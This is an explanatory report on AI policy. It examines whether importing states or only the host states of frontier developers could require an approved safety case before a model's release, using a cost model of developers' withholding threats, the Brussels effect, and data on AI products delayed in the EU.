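# Which governments could require approval of a frontier AI model before release?

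## Pre-approval, safety cases and the states that host frontier developers

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop them and offer them to users across most of the world. Other governments therefore regulate a technology made mostly by companies based outside their jurisdiction. Many of these governments worry about the same dangers, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The strictest rule they could adopt would prohibit release until a public authority had examined and accepted the developer's case that the model is safe. A developer could respond by submitting its case and waiting for a decision, or by leaving that market and releasing the model everywhere else.

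A government that requires approval before release loses access to the model if the developer leaves its market. It also gains little safety, because people elsewhere still use the model and some of the harm they could do with it crosses borders. If developers would stay and comply, many governments besides those of the United States and China have the power to require approval, though they have not yet tried to use it.

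### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The idea comes from older industries. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. The developer has to persuade a reader who presumes that the system is unsafe. The argument also has to be about an outcome, so a developer that shows only that it ran all the recommended tests has not made a safety case. It must also explain why passing those tests makes the system safe enough.

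In a very short safety case for a single danger, the claim might be that a person without training cannot use the model, as the company offers it online, to make a biological weapon. The argument would be that nearly all novices fail at several steps in making one, that the model does not get them past those steps, and that it still would not after a year of likely improvement in the tools around it. The evidence would be test results on each step, a report by outside experts who tried hard to get this help from the model, and a written judgement by biologists on where the threshold for danger lies.

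A real safety case would be far longer and would put numbers on "safe enough". In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. The sketch covers a model open to anyone with a free account. The safety case lapses once later improvements exceed a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new one.

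Both examples rely on the model being too weak to do the harm. That is the easiest argument to make, but it is becoming harder to use as models improve. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own in spring 2026. A developer cannot argue that such a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, so it would have to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model will not put its skills to catastrophic use. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for such systems. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades, though most practitioners there think they do. Critics say that safety cases create false confidence.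 A government that made release depend on a safety case would therefore be asking for a document that is hard to write and hard to judge, which gives a developer a reason to refuse beyond the paperwork involved.

### Publishing, notifying, recalling, approving

Governments can impose four different kinds of duty on a frontier developer, and public debate often confuses them. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing.

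Under a publication rule, a developer must disclose information but can release a model without approval. California's SB 53 is the clearest example. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, explains that the law's stricter tier covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, whereas a safety case concerns one particular system. The company must then follow its framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The National Law Review adds that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the deployment of a new model. No official has to read the report before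 the model is released.

A notification duty requires developers to inform an authority but not to wait for its consent. SB 53 also includes such duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk they find in their own use of models before or without releasing them. The EU's code of practice for these models sets more graduated deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health.

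These reports mostly come after the event, but a government could also ask for notice in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with companies telling the government about large training runs they are planning. Later, companies might have to submit a structured case that each run was acceptably safe, and later still wait for permission, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The last step would reverse the legal default, because an official could then stop a project by not replying.

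A recall power lets an authority order a model off the market after release. The EU's AI Act contains one, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to similar effect against two Anthropic models. Recall works best on a model that a company runs on its own servers and can switch off. It works badly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because an order to the developer can't retrieve the copies. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

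Under pre-approval, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and bases it on the American agencies that license aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Those agencies require a company to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it may sell. Some other legal requirements delay a sale without any official judging the product. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, carries standard warnings that nobody may sell the shares until the statement takes effect and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them. American securities law delays the sale to ensure disclosure, and no official vouches for the shares. An authority that approved safety cases would have to vouch for the model, at least in the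 sense of accepting that its risk was tolerable.

Some industries already combine pre-approval with safety cases. Buhl and colleagues list nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways, where a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses anyone to build or operate. A refinery or railway sits inside the territory of the regulator that licenses it, and its operator cannot serve the same customers from another continent, as a frontier developer often can.

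No jurisdiction yet requires an approved safety case for a frontier model. China comes close in one respect, since providers must register many public AI services before launch, but registration does not depend on the developer's argument that a model is safe. In the United States, the president's order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement, while the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government has since built one in practice. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, was still calling in August for mandatory American vetting before release, which suggests that the law did not already require it.

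The laws that have passed are much milder. CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the commitments that companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine share four elements: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. A regulator's consent is not among them. California and New York dropped even compulsory outside evaluation, a much smaller demand, from their bills before signature, and of the state laws that have passed, only Illinois's requires it. The political mood is part of the reason. In 2023 OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models. Since then, CSIS reports, the heavier state bills have failed and the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does.

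The situation outside the West is less clear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review from a Beijing-based international body, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. About a fifth had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risk and controlling deployment. That measure combines approval, mere filing, suspension and withdrawal, so the figure is weak evidence of how many countries could hold back a model before launch.

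### Where the developers are

Here, a host state is the state where a frontier developer has its headquarters, key staff and main computing. An importing state is a state or bloc whose people and firms use models developed elsewhere. Investment lawyers instead call the country that receives a foreign investment the host state, and the investor's own country the home state. If an American developer had a business in Paris, they would call France the host state and the United States the home state.

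A host state has authority over the people who decide on a release and the machines that hold the model. It can send inspectors to the company's premises or forbid the company to serve foreigners. An importing state can close its own market and fine the company's local business, but it usually can't control the model itself. A state where the company's stock is listed has further leverage, because a securities regulator can compel disclosure and an exchange can suspend trading.

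| Developer | Headquarters | Main research staff | Main computing | Stock listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco | Mostly United States | None; planned for first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco | Largely rented, mostly United States | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | London; parent company in California | London and California | Google's data centres, mostly United States | Nasdaq, through Alphabet |
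| Meta | California | Mostly California | Mostly United States | Nasdaq |
| xAI | California; parent company SpaceX in Texas | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis, Tennessee | Nasdaq, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Hangzhou and Beijing | China | None at the start of 2026 |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | China | Mostly China | New York and Hong Kong |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris | France and rented capacity | None at the start of 2026 |
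| Cohere | Toronto | Canada, with offices abroad | Rented, in Canada and the United States | None at the start of 2026 |

American leverage over frontier developers has grown during 2026, as they turned to the stock market for money. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator in May and raised $75 billion the next month, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic followed in the autumn. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had postponed it.

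Computing ties developers to the United States at least as firmly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's computers. All four suppliers are American, so the US government could still exert power over Anthropic through them if it moved its head office abroad.

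Three countries fit neither category neatly. Britain hosts part of a leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. British law therefore applies to people the company would find very hard to replace, although the parent company and most of the machines are in the United States. France hosts the head office and much of the staff of Mistral, and Canada hosts those of Cohere. Both are smaller developers, and neither is among the three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that the Center for American Progress puts clearly in the lead. France could require Mistral to get approval before releasing a model, but this would not affect the models that worry people most.

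### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The table may seem to support a strong claim, that only the United States and China, as host states, could make the release of a frontier model depend on an approved safety case. On this view, if any other government tried, the developer would respond by withholding, which means not offering the model there, or offering it later, while releasing it elsewhere. The government would get neither the model nor the safety case.

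The weak form leaves importing states more power, since they could impose the condition within their own territory. A developer might file a safety case in Brussels or Delhi to serve customers there, and release the model elsewhere on its own timetable. Residents would gain some protection from faults in the service they use, but none from a criminal abroad who attacked them with the same model.

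Any parliament can pass such a law, so legal authority doesn't distinguish the two forms, and "could" has to mean that the developer actually submits the document and waits. A single importing state would disprove the strong form if it got a leading developer to hold back its launch there until approval came. The weak form would be false only if the demand also changed what the developer does elsewhere, for instance because the company delays the launch everywhere, or because it finds one worldwide standard cheaper than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this last mechanism the Brussels effect, after the EU rules that have spread by it. CSIS doubts that it explains why frontier AI rules have converged so far, and points instead to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in all the negotiations at once.

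No importing state has yet blocked a frontier developer's release until it had approved a safety case. The evidence therefore has to come from related cases: AI products that companies held back because of less demanding rules, companies' threats to leave that governments ignored, and older industries in which small countries require their own approval of foreign products.

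## When a threat to withhold a model is credible

A threat is credible if the party making it would carry it out even after the other side refused to give way. A developer that threatens to keep its next model out of a country may mean it, or may only hope that the government will drop the rule. Companies have withheld some products and backed down over others. Which to expect depends on what each side stands to lose, and a little algebra makes those losses easier to compare.

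### What the developer compares

Suppose a developer has finished a model, but a government will not allow its release until an authority accepts a safety case. Let *m* be the extra profit per month that the developer would make by offering the new model in that jurisdiction. Only the extra profit counts because a developer that withholds a new model can usually keep selling the old one there. Let *L* be the number of months before a successor replaces the new model. Without an approval rule, the developer would earn an extra *m* × *L*.

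If the review takes *D* months, a developer that files can sell for only *L* − *D* months. There is also some probability *r* that the authority refuses, and then the developer sells nothing. The expected profit from filing is therefore (1 − *r*) × *m* × (*L* − *D*). To get it, the developer has to pay *K*, the cost of preparing the safety case, and accept *S*, the expected cost of other states then asking for the same. It does better by filing if

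(1 − *r*) × *m* × (*L* − *D*) > *K* + *S*

If the left side is smaller than the right, the developer does better by staying out, and its threat is credible.

*S* is the hardest of these costs to estimate, and it may be the largest. A developer that files with one government shows every other government that it can be made to file. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of whether the EU's AI rules would spread abroad, describes governments copying a foreign law because they expect it to serve their own goals. By its count, six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had already adopted rules similar to the GDPR, the EU's 2018 data-protection regulation. When governments copy a law, each later filing takes less work because the developer can reuse most of its safety case, but every new authority adds its own delay and chance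 of refusal.

Competition, however, weakens the threat by making *m* larger. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, describes business customers who use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as each new release changes which model is better. If OpenAI filed in a country and Anthropic stayed out, Anthropic would lose existing customers there as well as potential new ones. A threat is most credible when every leading developer would act on it.

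### What the government compares

Let *w* be the monthly value of the new model to the country's users and firms, and let *a* be the share of that value they could get from substitutes, such as older models or a competitor's. If the developer withholds the model, the country loses (1 − *a*) × *w* for each of *L* months. If the developer files, the country waits *D* months for a decision, and with probability *r* the model is refused and the country goes without it for the rest of the *L* months. The expected number of months without the model is therefore *D* + *r* × (*L* − *D*).

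On the other side of the ledger is safety. Let *G* be the value of the harm the rule prevents if the developer files, and *H* the value of the harm it prevents if the developer stays away. The government gains from a rule that the developer obeys if

*G* > (1 − *a*) × *w* × (*D* + *r* × (*L* − *D*))

and it gains from keeping the rule even after the developer has left if

*H* > (1 − *a*) × *w* × *L*

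*H* is probably well below *G*. With the model gone, the authority learns nothing about it and can't ask for better safeguards.

Substitutes reduce what users lose when a model is withheld, which helps a government stand firm. But a substitute that is nearly as capable may be nearly as dangerous, and then *H* falls too. Sacra points to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and that independent firms now run for their own customers. A country that lost access to a closed American model could turn to a similar model. That would help its firms, but the government would have exchanged a model whose developer can monitor and block users for one that anybody can modify.

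The threat changes policy only if the developer would withhold the model and the government would not accept the loss. If the developer would withhold it but the government would accept the loss, the government keeps its rule and goes without the model. A developer knows *K* much better than any official does, and only the government knows how much it would sacrifice for *H*, so each can bluff or misjudge the other.

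### How much profit is at stake

Company accounts give some idea of *m*, although none reports it directly. In 2025, Europe brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue, about 23%, and the United States $74.8 billion, about 37%, according to the regional table in Meta's annual report (reproduced in edgar.tools, 2026). However, Meta includes Russia and Turkey in "Europe", and the table sorts revenue by the address of the customer, usually an advertiser.

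The EU's own share is smaller. EMARKETER puts Meta's EU advertising revenue at $21.6 billion in 2024, or 13% of the company's total. *Proportion of EU revenue*, an unsigned set of notes, reports that Meta's finance chief gave a figure of 16% for the region where the EU's Digital Markets Act applies. The difference matters when a company or a minister says how much "Europe" is worth.

The loss from leaving a market also depends on how much of the revenue there is profit. Meta (2026) reported costs of $117.7 billion for 2025, which leaves an operating margin of about 41%. If its European business were as profitable as the rest, Meta would earn about $19 billion a year there. Anthropic's margin is much lower, with Sacra giving an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter of 2026. Both margins understate the profit a developer would give up by leaving a market, because it would save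 the cost of serving customers there but none of the cost of training the model.

Regional figures for frontier developers are sparse. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports from Anthropic's listing documents that about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The EU's share must be lower than that. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's model, was outside the United States, but a country can have many users and still account for little of the profit a developer would lose by withholding its model. The 2025 shares may already be out of date, because Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

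### A worked example

This example assumes that the EU accounts for 15% of a developer's profit, a figure between the two estimates for Meta. The other numbers are illustrative. A new model earns the developer an extra $1 billion a month worldwide, and a small importing state accounts for 0.5% of that. The safety case costs $20 million, the review takes three months, and the chance of refusal is one in ten.

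To estimate *S*, suppose that other states, worth a further 20% of worldwide profit, might copy the rule. There is a 40% chance that they do if the EU acts first and a 10% chance if the small state does. The developer would then lose as many selling months in those states as in the first jurisdiction. If a successor arrives after twelve months, the expected loss is 3.9 months (three of review, plus a tenth of the remaining nine). For the EU, *S* is therefore 0.4 × $200 million × 3.9, or $312 million.

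Unlike other states, the host state can stop the release everywhere, so all of the developer's profit is at stake. *S* is close to zero for the host state because other states could run their reviews during the same three months at no extra cost to the developer.

| | Small state | EU | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit at stake | $5m | $150m | $1,000m |
| **New model every 12 months** | | | |
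| Expected profit from filing | $41m | $1,215m | $8,100m |
| *K* + *S* | $98m | $332m | $20m |
| Developer's better choice | Withhold | File | File |
| **New model every 4 months** | | | |
| Expected profit from filing | $4.5m | $135m | $900m |
| *K* + *S* | $82m | $268m | $20m |
| Developer's better choice | Withhold | Withhold | File, unless moving abroad is cheaper |

In the twelve-month case, the small state's market alone would justify spending $20 million on a safety case, but the developer stays out because other governments might then demand the same. The EU comfortably gets its safety case, as would any jurisdiction with more than about 4% of worldwide profit, if others were as likely to copy it.

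The EU would not get a filing for a model that lasts four months. A three-month review takes up three quarters of that model's selling time, compared with a quarter for a model that lasts a year. *S* hardly shrinks, because the reviews in other states would take as long as before. The share of worldwide profit that a jurisdiction needs to get a filing therefore rises from about 4% to about 30%, which is more than any estimate for Europe.

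Frontier developers replace their models quickly. To explain one quarter of slower growth at Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, names three successive versions of its Opus model that users disliked. He thinks the company had fallen behind its rivals in practical quality, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months with the weaker product are expensive. An approval rule would cause that kind of loss if a rival's model were approved first, but not if it delayed every developer equally, because their ranking inside the country would stay the same.

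A faster review would help the EU more than a larger market would. Cutting *D* to one month in the four-month case raises the expected profit from filing to $405 million and lowers *K* + *S* to $124 million, so the developer again chooses to file.

To work out the government's side, suppose the new model is worth $1.5 billion a month to the EU's users and firms, and substitutes provide 80% of that. If a new model comes out every twelve months, a rule that the developer obeys costs users and firms about $1.2 billion in lost use, and a rule that makes it withdraw costs them $3.6 billion. The EU should adopt the rule only if it values the extra safety at more than $1.2 billion, and should hold out against a real withdrawal only if *H* exceeds $3.6 billion. If substitutes provide only half of the value, the cost of a withdrawal rises to $9 billion. If they provide 80% but a new model comes out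 every four months, obedience costs about $0.9 billion per model and withdrawal $1.2 billion. The threat is then much weaker, because approval already deprives people of most of what they would lose in a withdrawal.

### Why blocking local users does not work against a host

An importing state's rule covers offers to people on its territory, so a developer can obey it by making no such offers. A host state can write a broader rule that covers any release by a company based there, whoever the customers are. Blocking local users would then achieve nothing. (A host that regulated only sales to its own residents would give up this advantage, and its developers could withhold from it as they would from anyone else.)

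The developer would have to relocate to escape. Let *M* be its monthly worldwide profit from a new model and *T* the cost of relocating, including sales missed during the move. Obeying the host costs *K* + *M* × (*D* + *r* × (*L* − *D*)) for each model. With the illustrative numbers above, that is about $3.9 billion a year if models last twelve months and $9.4 billion if they last four. If *T* were $50 billion, the move would pay for itself in about thirteen years in the first case and a little over five in the second.

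*T* is hard to estimate, but the company would have to move its researchers and computing as well as its registered address. Asianet Newsable reports that the vast majority of the capacity in Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom would be in the United States. Sacra counts about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended prospectus, roughly half of them due before 2031. A company that moved abroad but kept renting American machines would still be within the US government's reach. The host government might also forbid the company to take its model abroad.

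A host's main difficulty is competition from the other host. A three-month wait in the United States does not slow a developer in Hangzhou, and American officials will count that against the rule even if no American company leaves.

### Bradford's five conditions

The Brussels effect requires a developer to change its product everywhere, not just file in one place. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU regularly achieves this without asking other countries to cooperate. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* contrasts the process with treaties and sanctions. Patrin (2021), reviewing Bradford's later book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws.

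Bradford sets five conditions: a large market, the regulatory capacity to make and enforce rules, the political will to make them strict, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product or practice that the company can't cheaply divide by region. Siegmann and Anderljung refined these for AI in 2022, working from the first draft of the EU's AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, which is the choice modelled above, and then whether to sell one version everywhere or a separate one in Europe.

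The EU's market is probably large enough to deter companies from withholding a model. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the global AI market at at least 15%, after comparing estimates based on AI spending (20%), software sales (22%) and economic output (15%). For EU rules to spread abroad, they add, companies must also sell across borders, and it helps if there are few of them, since a handful of large firms can more easily settle on the same response. EU chemicals rules spread because the industry was global, while its metals rules did not because metal firms mostly sold within their own regions. Frontier developers are few and sell nearly everywhere. However, a small group could also settle on withholding, which Siegmann and Anderljung do not consider there.

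In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford observes that few companies can afford to stop trading with Europe, which is surely true of Meta or Google. But a developer that withholds one model still sells its older models and other products there, so the pressure on it is much weaker than the size of the whole market suggests.

Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. An authority needs people who can tell a good safety case for a frontier model from a bad one, and such people are scarce everywhere. Capacity determines *D* and *r* in the algebra. Withholding is more attractive when a weak office takes months to reach an unpredictable answer than when a competent one decides quickly and refuses for reasons the developer could have foreseen.

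The strictness condition would be easy to meet, because the first jurisdiction to require an approved safety case would be stricter than all the others. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to regulate AI more strictly than the EU. That forecast seems less likely to hold after the US government's interventions in 2026.

Bradford treats consumers as a target that can't move, unlike capital, which can leave. Households in the EU fit her description. Multinational firms fit it less well, because a bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York may be able to run its AI work from New York. Siegmann and Anderljung thought ordinary users were unlikely to shift their purchases outside the EU, but they expected heavier rules to reduce supply over time, for instance because companies would take longer to bring products to Europe.

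The fifth condition, whether the company can divide its product by region, is where a frontier model fits worst.

### What a developer can change for one region

A developer can withdraw a chat service from one country without affecting users elsewhere, by refusing accounts and payments from that country or blocking connections from it. Its sales partners would have to block the model too, and about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. These partners also have large businesses of their own in Europe, which a government could put pressure on. Users can get around such blocks, but a company that only wants to comply with the law does not need a perfect one.

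Developers can also vary the safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, according to Sacra, but have different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to customers in trusted-access programmes. A developer could similarly release a version with stricter safeguards in Europe. Older digital services already differ by region. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) records that Meta agreed, under the Digital Markets Act, to give EU users a choice of less personalised advertising. Meta did not have to offer that choice anywhere else.

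A change in training is harder to confine to one region. If an authority insisted that a developer remove certain virology papers from the training data, the developer would have to train again from an early stage. It could keep a second model for the rest of the world, but it would then have to pay for two training runs and maintain both models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and they expected EU rules on foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, to spread abroad mainly where compliance required early forking. A developer also can't easily limit security for the stored model to one region, because a thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded server in one country has the same model that customers use elsewhere.

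Developers can't release an open-weight model in one market and keep it out of another, and this doesn't help any regulator. EU residents, for example, can download the files even if the licence excludes them.

### Local control and worldwide effect

A government can therefore succeed in two ways. It controls local availability if its decision determines whether residents can use the model, and it has a worldwide effect if its demand changes what the developer builds or what it releases elsewhere. In the twelve-month example, the EU gets local control but nothing gives it a worldwide effect. Local control would be enough to disprove the strong claim.

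Siegmann and Anderljung write the condition for a worldwide effect as an inequality. Let *P* be the developer's profit outside the EU from selling the EU-compliant version, and *N* its profit there from a version that ignores EU rules, both after the running costs of compliance. Let *F* be the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and *U* the cost of maintaining two versions. The developer sells the EU version everywhere if

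*P* > *N* − *F* − *U*

They assume for simplicity that a product which meets EU rules also meets every other country's. If another country's rules conflicted with the EU's, no single version could comply with both.

The inequality fails by a wide margin for a rule that only makes the developer wait. Selling the "compliant version" everywhere would mean launching nowhere until the EU had approved the model. With the illustrative figures above, a three-month wait in the other 85% of the market costs $2.55 billion, while *U* is little more than the cost of leaving one region switched off temporarily. The developer would launch elsewhere at once while seeking EU approval.

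The contents of the rule are more likely to spread. Once a developer has run demanding tests for one authority, it knows the results, and it would find it awkward to ignore a serious fault in countries that hadn't asked for the tests. A required change in training makes *U* large. But if that change made the model noticeably worse at biology or programming, *P* would fall well below *N* for customers everywhere, and the developer would have a stronger reason to leave the EU.

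Timing is also a problem, because an authority that reviews finished models sees each one after training is over, and quite possibly after customers elsewhere have started using it. Any change it demands in the training data will reach the rest of the world only in the next model, if at all. A government that wants to influence what developers build would have to state its requirements before training starts.

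## AI products held back from Europe, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American technology companies have released some AI products late in the European Union, or not at all, and have usually blamed EU law. The laws they cited protect personal data and competition, and none required proof that a model was safe. The delays are still useful evidence about pre-approval because they show what companies did when a large importing jurisdiction made a launch harder.

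### A count of 375 releases

The fullest count of these delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers recorded whether the model came to the EU or Britain later than to America, or never came. They then used public sources to judge the most likely main reason.

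Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, so roughly nine models in ten reached Europeans at the same time as Americans. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

GovAI looked for a cause in 68 cases. These seem to be the EU's cases (11% of 375, or about 41) and Britain's (7%, or about 26) added together, in which case a model held back from both would count twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, though not always to regulation alone. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. If the 68 is a sum, regulation was the main reason that between 8% and 11% of all releases were held back from the EU.

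The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had delayed a release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

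Britain is a useful comparison because it kept data protection rules very like the EU's when it left, so the wording of the law can't explain much of the gap between 11% and 7%. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to clarify how the rules apply to language models. Market size would have had the opposite effect, since the EU is worth far more to a developer than Britain. Language may account for some of the difference, because a product that works only in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU.

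The most capable models nearly always became available in Europe at the same time as in the United States. GovAI checked which model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the top model was never delayed in Britain and was delayed only once in the EU. In spring 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked first, people in the EU could not use it through the company's consumer web app until 71 days after Americans could. Programmers and businesses there could still build on the model from the first day through Anthropic's API, which connects it to other software.

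Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026, although developers released several models only to selected organisations, under trusted-access programmes. GovAI thinks that by then American national security policy may have been a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

GovAI suggests two reasons for the decline. First, the developers changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with proper compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Such developers would also be readier to file a safety case for approval. Second, regulators gradually clarified what data protection law required. If that was the main reason, a new and vaguely worded approval rule could bring the delays back.

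### What release dates cannot show

The count gives a small experimental model the same weight as a flagship, so the 11% doesn't measure how much capability Europeans went without. The count also leaves out anything a company changed or dropped before announcing it. Markeviciute's Euronews article, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, opens with the claim that EU data protection rules are stalling AI adoption. That goes too far, because release dates don't measure adoption and the 11% includes delays that had nothing to do with regulation.

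The companies' motives are even harder to establish, because GovAI relied on public sources, which for a delayed launch are likely to include the company's own announcement. A company has a reason to blame regulation if it wants a law changed or if its own engineers are running late. Some of the 56 delays may therefore have happened anyway. The dataset also cannot show how long a company would have waited under a different law. Meta and Apple explained their decisions at greater length than most companies, and the order of events helps in judging their explanations.

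### Meta and its multimodal models

In June 2024 Meta, which offers its Llama models as free open-weight downloads, was preparing to train new models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under the GDPR because its European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to wait. Meta put the training on hold. It also postponed the European launch of Meta AI, its chat assistant, arguing that the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

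A month later Meta told the news site Axios that it would soon release a multimodal Llama, which could handle images as well as text, but would not offer it in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its complaint was about training data and the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the model in Britain, where it saw less uncertainty under a nearly identical law, and to offer a larger text-only Llama in the EU.

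Meta carried out the threat through its licences. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it granted no rights in the multimodal versions to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. It repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, with wider effect because every model in that family was multimodal. Both licences made an exception for people using finished products, so a consumer in Madrid could still use an American app that ran on Llama 4.

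Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American debut, and at first offered only text chat. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had issued an opinion clarifying when a company may train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training it had paused. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, and Meta began that May.

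Much of this fits Meta's explanation. Meta stopped when a regulator asked it to, kept releasing text models, and resumed once regulators had given guidance. The Llama 4 licence fits less well, because Meta published it less than two weeks before announcing that the guidance was clear enough to train on Europeans' posts. Meta may have been cautious about images, which GovAI also found to be the harder case. But the licence excluded European businesses from using the models while European consumers could still use them through other companies' products, which is an odd way to protect Europeans' personal data.

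Meta appears to have stopped holding models back since then. GovAI found no late public releases by Meta or the other three companies between January and May 2026. But in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple objects to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that covers a few very large platforms. The Act requires Apple to make the iPhone's operating system work as well with other companies' products as it does with Apple's own. For most features this means opening a technical interface. More is at stake with an AI assistant, because it is useful mainly if it can read the user's messages and operate other apps, and rival assistants could claim the same access under the Act.

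The first delay came in 2024, when Apple said the Act would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, images and notifications, out of the EU that year. Apple launched it in the United States at the end of October and brought it to European iPhones in April 2025, a gap that *Siri AI*, an article on the French site Tom's Guide, puts at five months (Aymeric, 2026). In September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the Act, and Fortune (2025) reported that Apple's complaints included the delay of live translation through AirPods, its wireless earphones. The Commission replied that it had no intention of repealing the Act, and Apple brought live translation to the EU that December anyway.

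On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that autumn's software. Stan (2026) pointed out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that this time Apple gave no date for an EU release. Apple Watches in the EU would not get it either, because they depend on a paired iPhone.

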